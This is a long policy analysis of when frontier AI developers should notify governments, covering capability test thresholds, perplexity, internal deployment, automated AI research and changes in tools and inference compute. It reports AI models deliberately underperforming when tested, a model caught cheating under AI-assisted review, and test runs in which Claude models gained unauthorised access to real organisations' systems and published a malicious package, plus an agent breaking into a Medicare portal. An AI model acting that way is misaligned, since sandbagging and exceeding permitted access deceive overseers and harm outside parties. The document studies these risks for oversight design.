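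A general index combines many benchmarks, so it covers more kinds of work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government measure frontier models with an index like Epoch AI's, include some private benchmarks to make the result harder to game, and let outsiders test companies' internal models. The proposal is meant to slow development, but a notice duty would need the same measurements. Like time horizons, index scores are imprecise. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites a trend in which the best scores rise by 16.6 points a year, so that range equals about five months of progress at the frontier. Because an index averages over many benchmarks, it can also stay nearly flat while one dangerous skill improves a great deal.

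### How far models move between two tests

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m ÷ 3.6) in m months. They grow about 9% in two weeks, 21% in 30 days and 78% in three months, and reach about 3.2 times their original length in six months.

Suppose a government is worried about a time horizon of 100 hours, which is two and a half weeks of full-time work, and wants at least 30 days' warning. A model might pass the warning level on the day after a test, in which case the developer wouldn't find out until the next one. The warning level W has to leave room for both the interval between tests (I) and the warning time (T), measured in months:

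W = 100 ÷ 2^((I + T) ÷ 3.6).

The table applies this formula to four testing schedules. The last column divides the result by 2.3, in case the measured horizons are too low by the factor that ErnestScribbler found.

| Time between tests | Growth in that time | Warning level | Warning level with room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 76 hours | 33 hours |
| 30 days | 21% | 68 hours | 30 hours |
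| Three months | 78% | 46 hours | 20 hours |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | 26 hours | 11 hours |

A developer that tests every three months needs a warning level below half the level of concern, and one that tests every six months needs a warning level about a quarter of the level of concern. If the clause also gives the developer two weeks to send the notice, as the EU's does, the warning level has to be about 8% lower.

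The warning level for quarterly tests, including a margin for error, is 20 hours, and the best public models have already passed it. The level is still reasonable because, on the current trend, those models' successors will reach 100 hours about seven months after METR's November 2026 report. If the measurements turn out to be accurate, a notice triggered at 20 hours would come five to eight months early. That would only create some paperwork and make an office start preparing sooner than it had to.

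Slow tests also use up part of the margin. If a trial with novices takes eight weeks to run and score, time horizons will grow by over 40% on the current trend before the result arrives. A sensible clause would therefore base the duty to give notice on a quick automated test and use the slow trial as a follow-up.

All these figures assume that models follow the trend, but they may not. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a 2.4-fold increase. A doubling time of 3.6 months predicts a 1.6-fold increase over that period, and the slower trend forecasters used at the time predicts about 1.3-fold. If the same jump started from 45 hours, just under the 46-hour warning level for quarterly tests, the new model would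 have a horizon of 108 hours and the government would have received no warning.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real jump may have been much smaller or much larger. But the trend has changed before. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October of that year. Any margin calculated from the older trend would have been too small within months. It is safer to calculate the margin both from the trend and from the largest recent jump between successive models, and use the larger result.

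### What a developer should have expected

Developers know what training they have planned and see early results, information that public trends don't include. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A clause can use this information by requiring notice when a developer expects, or should expect from its own evidence, that a model will reach the level within 60 days.

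The law needs to define how probable a new level must be before a developer "expects" it. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with about a 20% chance of more than 40. A developer might hold the same forecast about its own models, under a law that requires notice if it expects them to pass 40 hours by the end of the year. If "expects" means more likely than not, the developer has nothing to report. If it means a chance of at least one in five, notice is due in January. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra thought it was much too conservative. The lower standard is better for notice, because giving notice is a light duty and even a professional's forecast of AI progress can look too low within weeks.

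The main weakness of this approach is that outsiders can't see what a developer expected. The clause could require developers to keep dated forecasts and submit them with each notice, so that officials could compare them with the models' actual abilities. One bad forecast would prove nothing, but a developer whose models always turn out stronger than it predicted should have to explain why.

Testing checkpoints doesn't require anyone to predict a model's abilities. In the worked example with 8 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning stage took 23 days. On the current trend, time horizons grow by about 16% in 23 days, but a single stage of reinforcement learning could improve a model by far more than that, so elapsed time is a poor guide to when to test during it. It would be better to test after each quarter of the planned operations, about every six days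 in this example, and to keep the same spacing if the developer extends the stage.

At that pace a developer can run only quick automated tests. A checkpoint from pretraining also needs some fine-tuning before it can attempt tasks. When a checkpoint passes the level, the ability already exists, so notice gives the government only the time between that checkpoint and the model's first use, which may be only a week or two.

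The expectation standard can therefore give the longest warning, and a warning level is the easiest to enforce, but both are of little use without regular checkpoint results. Forecasts need that data, and a warning level gives no advance notice if nobody tests the model until training is over.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of measure, perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. OpenAI usually calls that loss log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three word fragments that actually came next in a text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely fragments. On OpenAI's scale,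 GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics has a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

Log-perplexity is attractive for a notice duty because a developer can calculate it with little compute on any pretraining checkpoint, long before the model can carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also be forecast, but the forecast depends heavily on which period's trend is used. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, but almost three years at the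 rate of the preceding years.

Pachocki originally proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened this proposal a week later. Developers would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that enough safeguards were in place before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen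 to a developer that broke the rules.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, welcomes the data and offers to work on shared measures, but objects to basing a limit on perplexity. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Drawing on Anthropic's post, Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways of training.

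The first objection is correct and the most serious for a notice duty. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores 22 points apart. A trigger based only on perplexity would have required no notice for o3. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, does not lower perplexity. Ivanov's study of open models provides a rough estimate that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the results carried over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

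A developer could game a perplexity measure by making a capable model score worse. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never outputs it. Its perplexity on normal text is infinite, though it could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler change would also work. A developer could alter a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 so that, for one word fragment in every hundred, it gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion. Each of those fragments would contribute 20.7 to the sum, raising the average to 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o's. The developer could remove the alteration before using the model.

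Honest developers would also get inconsistent numbers. Companies split text into fragments in different ways, and the average depends on how many fragments there are. A model whose total over a page is 900 has a log-perplexity of 0.90 if the page is split into 1,000 fragments and 1.00 if it is split into 900. Ivanov corrected for this, and a regulator could do the same by dividing by the number of characters. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the change in perplexity between models of the same family is what matters at first, and a notice duty could use that change.

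The same article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. This is a good reason not to write a number like 0.70 into a statute as though it marked the start of a particular danger.

Kaplan's third objection has much less force against notice, because a developer that passes a notice level only has to send a notice. A developer held at a cap on perplexity can improve its models only by other means, so it has a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning. Pachocki also wanted limits to use other measurements alongside loss. In a notice clause, perplexity would work best as evidence for forecasts. If loss falls sharply during pretraining, the finished model will probably be stronger than planned, and the developer can then use the task tests to find out what it can do.

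### When test results are too low

Any trigger that uses test results will fail if the results understate what the model can do. This often happens because testers unintentionally fail to bring out the model's full ability. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts looks weak in a test with one attempt, though it would probably succeed within fifty. METR has also hypothesized, Techkoll reported, that models differ in how well they use extra output. If so, a fixed limit on answer length will understate some models' abilities much more than others'. A clause should require developers to test with at least as much computing power, and tools at least as good, as the model's users will have.

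Outside testers can't easily tell whether a company has met that requirement. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made its staff more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A checklist relies on truthful answers, but a false answer to a government office can carry a penalty, which is usually not the case for a poor effort at testing.

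A model may also underperform deliberately if it recognises that it is being tested and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having another AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but it also revealed many cases of the model cheating. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable. It also depends on the written reasoning being honest. Tests that closely resemble real work are harder to recognise. Using several different measures also helps, because a model would have to underperform consistently on all of them. Perplexity is a useful measure because a pretrained model that is only predicting ordinary text has no task to recognise.

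Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. By then METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR has since added harder tasks, but changing the tasks creates a problem for any law that sets a threshold in hours. If Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by early March and horizons had then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 60 hours by late November, but on the new tasks they reached 27. The difference could come from the new tasks, an overestimate in March, or both. A developer just under a 40-hour threshold would have a strong reason to prefer the new tasks.

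New tasks are also expensive, because timing three skilled people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks takes 6,000 hours. A statute should therefore leave the choice of tests to the authority and provide for periods when the current tests are too easy. It could, for example, require notice when the top of the uncertainty range passes the level. With a 40-hour level, that rule would have required notice for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, because its range went up to 66 hours. That might well have been a false alarm, but the alternative was to assume the model was safe because nobody could measure its ability.

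The last weakness is that if only a test result triggers the duty to give notice, the easiest way for a developer to avoid it is to test late, test lightly, or never test for the skill in question. The law can set dates for testing, fix a minimum list of tests, and require notice after a missed test as if the model had reached the level. It can also bring in outside testers, although a pre-release test by a government body isn't enough by itself. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, the developer could release its model if CAISI hadn't finished by the deadline.

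Outside testers also need to be able to pass on what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. That may be acceptable for the public, but a government office needs the evidence as well. Khan recommends filing a confidential, unredacted version of transparency reports with a regulator, and the same would work for test results.

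### How measured ability performs as a trigger

Measured ability does better than compute on the fourth of the six tests, whether a trigger catches the real jumps. No American compute threshold covered the imaginary model with 9.1 × 10^25 operations, but a cyber test on a checkpoint would have shown its new skill at finding software vulnerabilities. A general index might have missed that skill, so the clause should list several measures and require notice when a model passes the level on any one of them.

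How early the government gets notice depends on how the rule is written. If the rule sets no warning level below the level of concern and doesn't require forecasts, notice comes only after a model has reached the level of concern. If the rule requires monthly tests and sets a warning level at about two-thirds of the level of concern, the government can expect 30 days' notice in ordinary conditions, but possibly none after a large jump in ability.

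Developers can tell when the duty applies if the law names the test and the score that triggers notice. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, and that criticism would be fair for a clause that referred only to "dangerous capabilities." A list of numerical levels is clearer, though still less clear than a compute count, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores.

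An authority with access to the model can check a developer's test results by rerunning the tests with private tasks. It has no comparable way to check a declared number of operations for one stage of training. But rerunning tests is expensive because it requires skilled staff, computing power and a supply of tasks the developer has never seen. Without these, the authority must rely on the company's own results, and the remaining ways to avoid the duty to give notice (a weak test setup, an altered checkpoint, a deliberately low forecast) are hard to detect from outside.

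A developer that improves its models every week would still send few needless notices, because it passes each level only once. If levels are one doubling apart, it would pass three or four a year. Deciding which version of a model to test is harder. The same weights can fall below a level with a plain text interface and above it with good tools and a large reasoning budget, so a result is valid only for the setup tested.

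## Giving notice before a model is first used inside the company

A capability threshold works only if somebody tests the model well. A simpler trigger for notice is the first time staff give a model real work. A law can use this trigger regardless of the model's training compute or how it gained its abilities.

American law usually takes a model's release as its starting point, which can be much too late for notice. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. An agent used only inside the company can act on outside systems, as OpenAI's did when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Staff can also use a model to develop its successor, so a stronger model may be half finished by the time the government hears of the first one.

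Internal versions of a model can be more dangerous than the ones customers get. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run in-house "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Such a model may also have permission to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

### The lattice results of November 2026

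Unreleased models can also make discoveries that matter to the public. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind lattice cryptography while testing what unreleased Claude models can do. Lattice cryptography is a leading type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it. Anthropic shared drafts of its papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November 2026 and published the papers on 30 November.

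The attack is not currently a practical threat. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which a panel of cryptographers released the same day, explains why. When a system has a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, so making the components larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) against their smallest versions. The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten real systems.

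Several members of the panel received the results on 16 November, so outside experts and officials had them two weeks before the public did. Neither Otto nor CIRG gives a date for the discovery. No American law required Anthropic to report the model before using it this way, although California's quarterly summaries of internal use might eventually have mentioned it.

Those two weeks were notice of a finding, and notice of the model itself could have come earlier. If the model had been in use for four weeks before 16 November, a notice sent two weeks before its first use would have reached officials six weeks before the drafts did. The company couldn't have mentioned lattices, because nobody yet knew about the attack. But it could have reported that the model was unusually strong in mathematics, and officials could have arranged for cryptographers to review whatever the model found. Instead,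 the panel announced its formation only in the last days before publication, amid rumours that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a separate set of findings, which may matter more, in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government, but they are withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't judge how prompt the reports were. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company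 also decides what counts as prompt.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described another such result, an attack found with Mythos Preview that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. That attack also affected no system in use. An authority that asks for notice only after such models produce harmful results will have missed several good opportunities to prepare.

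### How laws from 2025 treat internal systems

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. All address risks that could arise inside a company, such as loss of human control, but have gaps that allow internal systems to go without oversight.

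Some of these gaps come from definitions. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. But the Act counts a company's own use as "putting into service", so a model that helps staff write code could be either exempt development or a system in service. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that stayed in-house. The developer would still have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

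The California and New York laws expressly cover internal use. But neither defines "extensively", the word that determines when a large developer must review its risk assessments. The word could refer to the number of staff using a model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the output. A developer could reasonably choose a different meaning for each model.

It is also unclear which changes require a fresh assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then changes throughout February with daily fine-tuning and new tool connections. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change looked important. The European code lists added tools and inference compute as reasons to update a report, but a developer must reassess only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the changes have materially undermined its earlier safety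 case. The developer makes that judgment itself.

The hardest gap to close is the lack of information, because outsiders can observe almost nothing about an internal model. Under the European code, developers must submit detailed model reports only for models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, the authority mainly gets a general description of the company's safety process. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because regulators need information to establish that the law applies but can't compel it until the law applies.

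Notice before first use would break the circle if the developer had to come forward without a request. Acting at this stage has political support. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. The SAFE AI draft would require such testing. A notice duty is much less burdensome than a testing requirement, but it needs a workable definition of deployment just as much.

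### Four meanings of first use

A hypothetical laboratory trains three models at a time, and each produces a checkpoint worth trying about once a week, or about 150 a year in total. Thirty of these reach staff outside the training team, fifteen carry out AI research tasks, and ten get permission to change company systems. With these invented numbers, the laboratory would give between 10 and 150 notices a year, depending on which step counts as first use.

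| What counts as first use | Notices a year | Would it cover the lattice work? | What an exemption for research and testing would let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee has access | 150 | Yes | Nearly everything, since the first users are researchers |
| Staff outside the training team use it | 30 | Yes, if the testers were on another team | Use by every other research team |
| It can change company systems | 10 | Probably not | Agents that write and run code for experiments |
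| It carries out AI research | 15 | No | The whole category |

Requiring notice before any employee uses a model is the clearest rule, but it is also the least useful. Five such laboratories would send 750 notices a year, about three every working day, and most would concern checkpoints that someone tried for an afternoon and abandoned.

Requiring notice when use spreads beyond the training team removes most of these. That is also roughly when a model goes from being an experiment to being a tool. But the company decides who is on the training team, and it could include 500 people, among them the engineers who would use the model for ordinary work. A drafter could limit the team to, say, 25 named people.

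Permission to change company systems is easier to establish, because an administrator has to grant it and the system normally logs the date. It also matters for safety, because a model with this permission can alter code or start a training run. But a model can prove a theorem without it, so this definition probably wouldn't have covered the lattice work. It might not have covered the Medicare breach either, where the agent used its internet access. The definition should therefore include access to outside systems as well as the company's own.

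"Use in AI research" is the hardest to define at a company where almost everyone does AI research. If the phrase included studying the model, it would apply to every checkpoint. It should mean that the model does research work itself, such as designing experiments, writing the code for them, or producing training data for another model. That would still cover a model that fixes one line in a researcher's script, so the clause should set a minimum amount of work that the model must do before notice is required.

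Requiring only one notice for each named model would reduce the number of notices but miss important gains in capability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in May 2026, only a month after the model's launch. The checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The rule would not have required notice of this checkpoint, although it was the version that officials most needed to know about.

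A better rule would require the developer to notify the government before a checkpoint first gets access to company or outside systems, or first carries out AI research, if it is clearly stronger than the last checkpoint reported. If "clearly stronger" means a doubled time horizon, the developer would again give three or four notices a year. As with a missed capability test, the clause should treat an untested checkpoint as stronger, which gives the developer a reason to test it before connecting it to any system.

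### What counts as research

Developers will ask for a research exemption, and they have a good case. Staff have to try a model before they can describe it, and nobody benefits from a formal notice about a checkpoint that can't yet follow instructions.

But Anthropic's lattice results came out of testing, and so did the unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. A clause that exempted "research, testing and development" would have exempted the use of the models that produced these discoveries. It would also exempt an agent that writes the training code for the next model, because that work is development.

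The exemption should therefore depend on what the model can access and how its output is used. Kwon and Casper discuss functional criteria, such as whether a company relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, and mechanical ones, such as a cap on the total computing power used to run it. They find that functional criteria track the risk more closely but are hard for regulators to verify, while mechanical limits are easier to verify but likely to cover too much or too little.

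Suppose a law exempts tests until a model has used 10^21 operations of inference compute. A model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so the allowance is 2.5 × 10^9 tokens, enough for 2,500 test attempts of a million tokens each. That would cover a reasonable first round of tests and stop a company from running the model for months and calling it testing. But 2,500 long attempts might also be enough to find a serious weakness in an encryption scheme, and any allowance low enough to rule that out would make ordinary testing impossible.

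A sound exemption would use both kinds of limit. The model would run on isolated computers, with no internet connection and no permission to change company systems. Staff would use its output only to measure the model, and the exemption would end when the allowance ran out. If a test produced a finding that could seriously harm outsiders, the developer would have to report it within a few days, even though the model itself was exempt from notice. That duty would have applied to the cryptographic weaknesses and replaced "promptly" with a deadline.

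### When models do AI research

AI research deserves the most attention of all internal uses because a better model can help a company build the next one sooner, so every dangerous ability may arrive earlier. Companies also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep this use private. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI researchers running several coding agents at once, while people still set priorities and judge results.

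Experts disagree about where this leads. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, summarises an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown research centre. Some observers expect full automation, with rapid acceleration and less human control. Others regard AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier pace. That estimate makes the mundane view harder to hold, though it doesn't establish how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research.

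ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint for federal law, contains the most detailed proposal for disclosure. Each covered developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how far it has automated its AI research. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change. The proposal is modeled on American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and announce major events within days. ARI's October framework on the same subject, which DiMolfetta reported, came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

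The reports would be based on figures that an auditor can check, mainly the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research. Companies would also report how many of the outputs a person examines. Their own estimates, such as how many researcher hours AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

Suppose AI agents control 3,000 of the 20,000 chips a company uses for experiments, or 15%. Within a week of a new checkpoint's arrival, they control 9,000, or 45%. The agents used to make 1,000 code changes a day, and people reviewed 200 of them. The agents now make 5,000 a day, but people can still review only 200, so the share reviewed falls from 20% to 4%. An official could tell from either the agents' share of chips or the share of changes reviewed that something important had happened, even if the new checkpoint took few operations to train and the company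 had no plans to release it.

The share of computing power can also be misleading. If a new model chooses experiments twice as well as the old one and controls the same 3,000 chips, research speeds up but the share stays at 15%. Or a company could keep a person nominally in charge of each experiment and classify none of the work as autonomous. ARI tries to prevent this with a test of meaningful oversight, based on whether supervisors have the time and information to assess what the agents do and can intervene before the company uses the results.

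ARI's design has an advantage over most American duties because it applies to the company's research as a whole. A developer is covered if it has trained, or started to train, one model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Once covered, it would have to report on automated research even if smaller models did all of that research. A company that kept every training run below 10^26 operations would not be covered, and Kaplan thinks a frontier developer might manage this.

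However, the proposal's deadlines are too late for advance notice. The filing for a material change is due after the company discovers the change, and the quarterly report may come even later. A drafter could keep ARI's measures but require the developer to give notice before it lets a new checkpoint start experiments without a person approving each one. The company would know about this beforehand because it decides whether to grant that authority.

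Some developers accept the principle. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's argument that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems "are driving research progress" inside laboratories. Khan notes that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law would have CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. To do so, CAISI would need the kind of data that ARI wants companies to file.

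### Burden, secrets and delay

The burden depends mostly on the definition. If each notice takes two days of staff time, the imaginary laboratory would spend 300 days a year on notices under the "any employee" rule and 20 under the rule on changing company systems. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can spare 20 days of staff time, and probably 300. The authority is likely to have more trouble finding staff time, and the notices would achieve little without technical staff to read them. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

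Trade secrets are a bigger concern for internal models than for released ones, because a notice can reveal what a company will sell next year. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets, but point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already handle comparable information. ARI would exempt the filings from freedom of information requests and protect developers from being penalized solely for a truthful disclosure. The notice can also leave out how the company trained the model, since officials can prepare for most dangers if they know what the model can do, what it has access to and how well the company protects it.

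Companies have good reason to worry about leaks from the authority. A single office would hold a list of the country's strongest unreleased models, which foreign spies would want to read. Even vague information can move markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared in early December as investors tried to interpret conflicting warnings about encryption.

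Companies also leak information. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, including a draft announcement of the model. But a leak from the authority could be worse, because it could expose every company at once. To limit that risk, the notice could give only the model's name, its broad level of ability and a contact person, while the test results and security plans stay at the company, where officials can inspect them.

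The strongest objection concerns safety work. Researchers need early access to a model to find its flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If staff had to wait two weeks before testing each checkpoint, they would find problems later. The exemption for isolated tests answers most of this objection, since the company can send the notice while those tests run. It doesn't cover using a new model to audit other models or search the company's own code for vulnerabilities, because that work can't be done in an isolated test. For such work, the law could allow notice on the day it starts. The government would then lose its two weeks of warning, and companies might describe more of their work as safety research, so the concession should cover only named projects with a fixed end date.

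### Good timing, weak verification

This trigger does well on timing. For Mythos Preview, a duty to notify two weeks before first use would have given officials at least eight weeks' notice before the announcement. The trigger covers capability gains from both early and late in training, but it does little to cover improvements after first use, when engineers give the same checkpoint better tools.

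Developers can tell whether the duty applies if the law refers to permissions they grant, but not if it relies on a word like "extensively". The combined rule of access and ability would keep needless notices to a manageable number, while a rule covering every employee's first look at a checkpoint would produce too many to manage.

The main weakness of this trigger is that it is hard to verify. Outsiders can at least partly check a compute count or a capability test, but only the developer's logs show who first used a model and when. When the company later releases the model, officials could compare those logs with the company's notices and penalize it if it used the model before reporting it. That check would come late, and it wouldn't happen at all for models that are never released. For those, the authority would depend on inspections and whistleblowers. Kwon and Casper note that California's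 law protects some employees who report concerns, but New York's doesn't.

The main way to avoid giving notice is to relabel the model's use or its users. A company can call real work a test, move users onto the training team, or let a subsidiary or contractor use the model first. The law can count use by affiliates and contractors as the company's own and exempt tests only if they are physically isolated, which an inspector can check. A company willing to falsify its access logs would still escape detection unless an employee reported it.

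## Giving notice when tools, scaffolding or inference compute change

Even if a developer reports a checkpoint before its first use, officials can still have a poor idea of what it will be able to do a month later, because engineers may have connected it to the internet or let it work for days rather than minutes. A notice duty can cover such changes directly, but the drafter has to pick out the few that matter from an enormous number.

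### What the same weights can do with more

Internet access lets a model look up what it doesn't know and reach other people's systems. Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, let it act on a system as an authorised user. The damage from a mistake depends on what the credentials allow the model to do. An agent that can read a company's code might leak it, while one that can also publish code might break the product for every customer.

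Long-term memory lets a model work on longer projects. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it loses track of what it has tried. If the scaffolding stores the model's notes, the model can resume the next day without repeating failed attempts.

Running copies of an agent in parallel mainly adds speed. If a job has 100 independent parts that each take an agent eight hours, one copy needs 800 hours, or about a month, while 100 copies need only eight hours. The copies are no more skilled, but someone defending a computer network against them would have eight hours to react instead of a month.

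A larger reasoning budget lets each copy think for longer. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played far better when it searched through possible moves than when its network chose a move unaided. For language models, researchers often find that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney also derive this pattern from theory in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). If going from one unit of compute to ten adds eight points, going from ten to a hundred adds another eight. A drafter should therefore measure changes in the budget as multiples.

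### Tests that reached the real internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it hacking exercises against fictional targets in a closed environment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a misconfiguration in an outside partner's system had left the internet connection open, though the prompts told the models they had no internet access. In seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

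In a sealed environment, the same models would have attacked only fictional targets, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred. Nobody had retrained the models or given them more computing power.

Access doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted misconduct this severe. Closed tests may reveal little about how a model will behave outside them, which is a good reason to tell officials about new access even when the model's test scores haven't changed.

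The incidents also expose a weakness in any duty to give notice before granting access, because nobody decided to grant it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its partner knew about the open connection. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and found three incidents the next day. The fourth, from January, was not discovered until August.

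A clause should therefore cover any access a model actually has, intended or not, and require developers to check that a test environment is isolated before each use. A developer that found an open connection would close it and have nothing to report, which is better than a notice. The exemption for isolated tests should depend on the same check. Without it, these runs would have qualified for the exemption even though they were not actually isolated.

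Planned internet access is much easier for a notice requirement to cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the accidental connections with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that test, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and their decision to do so could have triggered a notice.

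### Three ways to regulate inference

A legislature could extend notice duties to inference, which existing compute thresholds don't count. It could require a report when a single use of a model exceeds a set number of operations, or it could count inference compute along with training compute. It could instead attach duties to the deployed system, meaning the model with its tools, permissions and budget.

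*Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms that could support such rules. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use. The table gives some examples and how each could be used in a notice duty.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens, including reasoning tokens | In use | Whether the budget for a task has grown |
| Access controls and permissions for agents | In use | Whether a model has a new kind of access |
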